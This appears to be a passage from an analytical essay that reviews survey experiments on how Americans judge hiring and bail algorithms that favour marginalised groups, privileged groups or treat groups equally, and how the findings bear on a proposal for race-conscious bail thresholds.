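Each participant read about an algorithm that had learned from past human decisions. In the version 598 people read, the algorithm scored job applicants and recommended whom to interview. In the version the other 595 read, it scored defendants' risk of reoffending and recommended whom to release on bail.

Each participant read one of four versions of the description. In the affirmative version, the algorithm was more likely to recommend people from historically marginalised groups than other people with similar qualifications or criminal records. In the discriminatory version, it favoured historically privileged groups in the same way, and in the equal-treatment version, it was equally likely to recommend people from any group. A control version left out how the algorithm treated groups. None of the versions used the words "affirmative" or "discriminatory".

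Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was and how much they trusted and supported it, each on a seven-point scale. The table gives the gaps between the average ratings, in points.

| Rating | Hiring: equal treatment over affirmative | Hiring: affirmative over discriminatory | Bail: equal treatment over affirmative | Bail: affirmative over discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
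| Fairness | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Trust | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Objectivity | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Support | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The gaps in the last column are small enough to be due to chance, but the others are not. In hiring, people thought favouring the marginalised was worse than equal treatment but better than favouring the privileged. In bail, they rated the two kinds of favouritism about equally badly, with the affirmative algorithm 0.6 to 1.0 points below the control. The type of algorithm explained roughly 14% to 19% of the variation in hiring ratings and 16% to 24% in bail ratings, which are large effects for this kind of experiment.

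The affirmative algorithm surprisingly did worse in bail than in hiring. Defendants do not compete for release the way applicants compete for interviews, so people who objected mainly because somebody else loses out should have minded the bail algorithm less. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may see crime as an individual choice, or may be thinking of the victims if a released defendant reoffends, but they did not test either explanation.

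### Politics in one experiment, race in the other

The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm, and the worse they rated the discriminatory one. The estimated trend implies that the most conservative participants thought the two about equally fair, while the most liberal thought the affirmative one fairer by about 1.5 points. Race made no clear difference.

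In the bail experiment, participants who did not identify as white rated the affirmative algorithm 0.8 points fairer than white participants did, and supported it 0.9 points more. Opinions of the other bail algorithms did not clearly differ by race. Liberals again seemed to view the affirmative algorithm more favourably, but this could have been chance. Only about 150 people read each version, of whom perhaps 50 were not white, so either experiment could have missed a modest difference.

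Liberals and racial minorities seem to have preferred equal treatment to affirmative algorithms, as other participants did. The abstract of Lima and colleagues' paper combines the two results and concludes that these groups rate affirmative algorithms as positively as equal-treatment ones, but the paper's own estimates do not support this. In hiring, the trend implies that even the most liberal participants thought the affirmative algorithm about 1.2 points less fair than equal treatment, and supported it about 0.7 points less. In bail, non-white participants rated the affirmative algorithm about 1.4 points less fair than equal treatment, assuming they made up a third of each version's readers, as they did of the whole sample. Liberals and minorities differed from other participants mainly in thinking that favouring the marginalised is better than favouring the privileged.

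### Telling people about injustice

Zhang's argument starts from the injustice of American society, but Lima and colleagues found that prompting people to consider that injustice made no significant difference to how they rated any of the algorithms. Before rating them, about a third of participants read two paragraphs on how companies' or courts' decisions had long favoured privileged groups, and then rated how fair such decisions are in the United States. Another third only rated the fairness of these decisions, and the rest did neither.

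The bail participants had taken the message in. Those who read the paragraphs rated bail decisions about 0.6 points less fair than those who only gave the rating. They became more convinced that the system was unjust, but no fonder of an algorithm that might offset the injustice. (The hiring experiment is a weaker test, because the researchers recruited the people who read the paragraphs a week after the others.)

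A message about biased policing did change people's minds. For *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers asked Americans in July 2020 to choose between a pretrial risk tool that ignores race and one that uses it. Of those given no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, though this group had only about 60 people. Another group first read that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so a race-blind tool overestimates the risk Black defendants pose. Their average preference was close to neutral. The passage had a similar effect on computer scientists and lawyers.

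Lima and colleagues' message described a history of injustice, whereas Nyarko and colleagues' message explained how ignoring race produces mistakes. Many respondents who chose the race-specific tool said that it would predict better, and hardly any said that it would release more Black defendants. They were accepting a correction to the tool's predictions, which is much less than Zhang proposes.

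Nyarko and colleagues came closer to testing a preference with a third group, who saw only how many people each tool would release. The race-blind tool released half the defendants of each race. The second tool released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants, and the more Black defendants it released, the fewer white defendants it released. Support for the second tool rose with the share of Black defendants released, but never reached the level produced by the passage about policing. Zhang's proposal might get more support because it would not jail more white defendants.

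Information about injustice can also have unexpected effects. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025), a companion study by Lima's team with 716 participants and a hiring algorithm, such information made people from advantaged groups more negative about discriminatory algorithms but people from disadvantaged groups more positive about them.

### Who counts as marginalised

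Lima and colleagues think that people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who is marginalised. They asked participants to name the marginalised groups that came to mind. About 82% mentioned racial minorities, 23% women or men, 16% people on low incomes and 13% LGBTQ+ people. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities in both experiments, and white participants were less likely to do so in the bail experiment.

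These patterns fit the divisions over the affirmative algorithm, but they do not show that one caused the other. The analysis compares groups of participants and does not test whether individuals who named more groups as marginalised also liked the affirmative algorithm more. It also leaves most of the opposition unexplained. Four in five participants named racial minorities, so many of those who preferred equal treatment must have agreed that these minorities are marginalised.

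About 21% of participants in the bail experiment mentioned people on low incomes, twice the share in the hiring experiment. The descriptions did not name any group, so some of these participants may have pictured an algorithm that favours poor defendants.

### How far the results apply to Zhang's proposal

The bail participants judged a description that differed from Zhang's proposal. They read that the algorithm "was found to be prioritizing" marginalised groups, which sounds more like a discovered fault than a deliberate policy. The description gave no reason for the preference and mentioned neither basic capabilities nor what detention does to jobs, families and neighbourhoods. It also left out the size of the adjustment and the expected number of additional offences. People who knew all this might be more sympathetic, or the crime figures might put them off further.

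Lima and colleagues recruited American residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the participants leaned slightly liberal. A politically representative sample would probably have liked the affirmative hiring algorithm a little less.

### Weighing needless detention against crime

Surveys that ask people to make trade-offs give a more complicated picture. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) had about 9,000 Americans choose repeatedly between two decision makers, each a human or an algorithm. About half considered pretrial release, and saw the crime rate under each decision maker and its false positive rates for white and minority defendants.

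| Change of one percentage point | Fall in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Higher crime rate | 1.1 points |
| Higher false positive rate for minority defendants | 0.8 points |
| Higher false positive rate for white defendants | 0.6 points |
| Wider gap between the two false positive rates | 0.2 points |

Respondents cared most about crime, though Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that the word "crime" itself may have increased the weight they gave it. They cared least about equal error rates, yet they considered it roughly a third worse to detain minority defendants needlessly than white defendants. This difference was especially large among Democrats and non-white respondents, and disappeared among Republicans.

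This is probably the best evidence that part of the public would give extra weight to detention in minority communities. However, the respondents may have been thinking of past discrimination rather than harm to neighbours. When asked directly, more of them named fairness as their top priority than low false positive rates (26% against 20%), but their choices depended much more on the false positive rates.

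People also seem to tolerate some unequal treatment of similar cases. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), Americans judged cases in which similar defendants got opposite outcomes. They called the result fair about 56% of the time when they could see the defendants' race, and the rate was not significantly different when they could not. They may have noticed other differences between the defendants, but people strictly committed to formal equality would probably have called the results fair less often.

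People also disagree about which kind of equality a bail tool should have. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked people to choose between imperfect models, and found that a sizeable share strongly preferred each side of every trade-off. Participants also did not agree that a model was better than a human judge. In a 2020 referendum, California's voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessments. The roughly $10 million campaign against the plan had portrayed the tools as discriminatory.

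### Giving up accuracy or efficiency

Outside criminal justice, many Americans will accept a less accurate algorithm if it narrows a gap between groups. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, gave 1,975 people a series of choices about lending, insurance and healthcare. Each choice was between a more accurate algorithm that ignored group membership and a less accurate one that affected groups equally. People chose the second 65% of the time when it was five percentage points less accurate, but only 39% when it was 20 points less accurate. Democrats chose it about twice as often as Republicans (66% against 33%).

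A follow-up study with 594 people made the harm to individuals explicit. In one version, the more accurate algorithm wrongly refused loans to 5% of qualified men and 25% of qualified women, while the alternative wrongly refused 15% of both. Respondents had an estimated 73% chance of choosing the alternative, even though it trebled the rate of wrongful refusals for men. When the gap under the more accurate algorithm was only four percentage points, the chance fell to 29%. These respondents were willing to accept more errors for one group in order to reduce errors for the other, but only to close a large gap. Zhang's proposal goes further, since it would keep favouring Black defendants after error rates were equal.

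People seem more generous when deciding who gets help. In another version of their poll about free rides to court, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that only 19% of 144 Americans chose the plan that would keep the most people out of jail overall. People are also more willing to make sacrifices to remedy a specific past wrong. *When is Affirmative Action Fair?*, a survey experiment with a representative American sample, found that a majority supported costly compensation for workers whose job prospects had suffered from discrimination in their education. Such compensation is closer to Ho and Xiang's remedy for identified discrimination than to Zhang's argument.

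### Acceptance and justification

The popularity of equal treatment does not show that it is right. Some participants may have shared the white defendant's objection that his liberty is worth as much as anyone's, while others may have feared more crime, and the ratings don't show which. In the survey by Nyarko and colleagues, people with no information answered almost exactly like people who had read that the race-specific tool would release *fewer* Black defendants. Much of the opposition to using race may therefore come from a mistaken assumption that it would hurt Black defendants. Support for using race does not show that it is right either, since people may favour a rule because they expect to gain from it.

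Zhang would let local voters weigh fairness against safety, but if Anderson is right about what citizens owe one another, they still owe it when a majority votes against it. Opinion matters more to whether an adjustment would last, because judges who think a lenient threshold is unfair can override it, and voters can replace the officials who introduced it.

The objection that leniency would stigmatise Black people is different, because it depends directly on how the public reacts. These surveys asked people about algorithms and decisions, but did not measure whether a lenient rule changed their views of the people it favoured. Researchers could test this by describing a race-based threshold to some participants and a neighbourhood-based one to others, giving the court's reason in each case, and measuring attitudes towards Black defendants.
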